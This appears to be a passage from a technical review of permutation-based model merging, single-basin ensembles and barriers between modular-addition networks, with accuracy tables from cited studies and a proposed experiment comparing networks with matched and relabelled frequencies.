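Permutations can also help networks that have nothing to match. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, look for the permutation that makes two networks interfere least. For each hidden layer, let a and b be the activations of networks A and B, and let W_A and W_B be the weights of the next layer. The search minimises the average over many inputs of

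‖W_A P b‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ a‖²

The first term measures how strongly A's weights respond to B's permuted activations, and the second measures the reverse. Both terms become relatively small in very wide networks even without a permutation, which helps explain why plain averaging works in those networks. The search can treat each layer separately, but each layer is a quadratic assignment problem, so the solution is approximate.

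The table gives the test accuracy of the average of two networks trained on the same data, over three pairs.

| Network and data | Width | Original networks | No permutation | Weight matching | Least interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MNIST | 512 units | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Plain, Fashion-MNIST | 512 units | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1× | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
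| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 2× | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 32× | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

Avoiding interference worked better than matching in every row except the first. In most cases the loss also came close to that of the original networks, but only after rescaling the outputs.

The method also merged networks trained on different data. One ResNet-20 learned the first five classes of CIFAR-10, another learned the last five, and both used the same five outputs. The merged network reached 83.3% accuracy on the combined test set, compared with 79.5% for averaging the two networks' outputs. Weight matching did worse than averaging the weights without any permutation. Ito and colleagues added the weights for their own method but averaged them for the others, so the losses are hard to compare. The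 accuracies are easier to compare because doubling every weight in a ReLU network without biases doesn't change which output is highest.

These results weaken the argument that different features must produce a barrier. Even if no permutation can match two sets of frequencies, a permutation might still let both sets work side by side in the averaged network. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed has little room for this, because under any permutation at least 354 of its 512 hidden units would have to serve both networks. Shared units can still work if their unwanted contributions cancel, but nobody seems to have searched for a permutation that achieves this on modular addition.

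### What an ensemble loses in one basin

An ensemble keeps its networks separate and averages their outputs. It works best when the networks make different mistakes, so researchers usually train them from different random starts. Permuting a network's hidden neurons leaves its outputs unchanged, so if permutations could move all the networks into one basin, that basin would contain an ensemble just as good as the original.

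Lion and colleagues measured how well an ensemble can perform when all its members stay in one basin. They trained a network until further runs from it would stay linearly connected, then made five copies and continued training each with a different data order. In another version, they also trained each copy to imitate a network from a different basin (distillation). The table shows test accuracies.

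| Network and data | Average single network | Ensemble from separate starts | One basin | One basin with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 78.2% | 75.9% | 77.6% |
| ResNet-20, Tiny ImageNet | 55.4% | 62.9% | 59.8% | 62.6% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 54.9% | 59.9% | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Vision Transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 35.6% | 44.1% | 39.5% | 42.3% |

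Keeping the ensemble in one basin did little harm on CIFAR-10, but it removed about half of the ensemble's benefit for ResNet-20 on the harder datasets. Distillation recovered most of the loss for ResNet-20 and less of it for the Vision Transformers.

Distillation helped the single-basin ensemble mainly by improving its individual members. On CIFAR-100, the average ResNet-20 member rose from 73.5% to 75.3%, while combining the members still added a little over two points. When Lion and colleagues applied the same distillation to networks from separate starts, that ensemble reached 78.4%, 0.9 points above the single-basin ensemble. A single basin can therefore hold a strong ensemble, but finding one this way requires training networks in other basins first.

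Modular addition shows why ensembles benefit from varied networks. With p = 113, averaging the outputs of two ideal networks that both use only frequency 14 leaves the right answer's lead over the runner-up unchanged. Averaging a network that uses only frequency 14 with one that uses only frequency 35 makes that lead about 14 times as large. If networks with different frequencies lie in different basins, an ensemble confined to one basin would miss this gain.

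### A decisive experiment on modular addition

The obvious experiment is to train many networks, record their frequencies, and compare the barriers for pairs with the same frequencies and pairs with different ones. But same-frequency pairs almost never arise by chance. Even with relabelling, 400 networks would provide only about one matching pair, and by a rough count, the best relabelling would usually match only two of five frequencies.

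Researchers could create the pairs instead:

1. Train network A normally and record the strength of each frequency in its embedding and logits.
2. Start network B with an embedding that contains only A's frequencies, pointing in new random directions, and train all its weights. Check that the frequencies survive.
3. Relabel B to make a copy, B′, that has no frequencies in common with A. Most relabellings do this.
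4. Compare the barrier between A and B with the barrier between A and B′, before and after alignment.

B and B′ are equally good solutions, so if their barriers with A differ consistently across many such trios, the frequencies must be the cause. Testing ordinary pairs from separate runs would then show whether the result also holds for networks whose frequencies nobody chose.

Each comparison should use weight matching, a straight-through estimator, and the search for least interference. For transformers, it should also allow rotations of the residual stream, because B's waves point in random directions, and a permutation may not be able to align them with A's. Matching A to a shuffled copy of itself would test whether each search can find a permutation known to exist. The measurements should include loss, accuracy, and loss after rescaling the logits, with the scaling factor fitted on one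 part of the table and tested on the rest.

| Barrier between A and B, aligned | Barrier between A and B′, aligned | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High on every measure | Different frequencies separate basins, as Nanda argued |
| Low | High only for loss without rescaling | Shrinking logits cause the barrier |
| High | High | The search or some other difference is to blame |
| Low | Low | Different frequencies can share a basin |

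The comparison needs repeating at widths from 128 to several thousand hidden units and at weight decays from 0 to 1. Width and weight decay also affected the barriers that Ito and colleagues measured between unpermuted image classifiers. Comparing B with B′ at each setting separates their effects from the effect of the frequencies. It could also reveal a width above which the frequencies stop mattering.

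Two additions would take little extra work. The first is to align several same-frequency networks with A and measure the barriers among them, which would test the strong claim. The second is to apply the final permutation to checkpoints of A and B from before they grokked, which would test the simultaneous claim and show when during training the barrier between A and B′ appears. Training 400 networks would take roughly a week on one graphics card, at the rate of about 25 minutes per run that Tian and colleagues report for their transformer.
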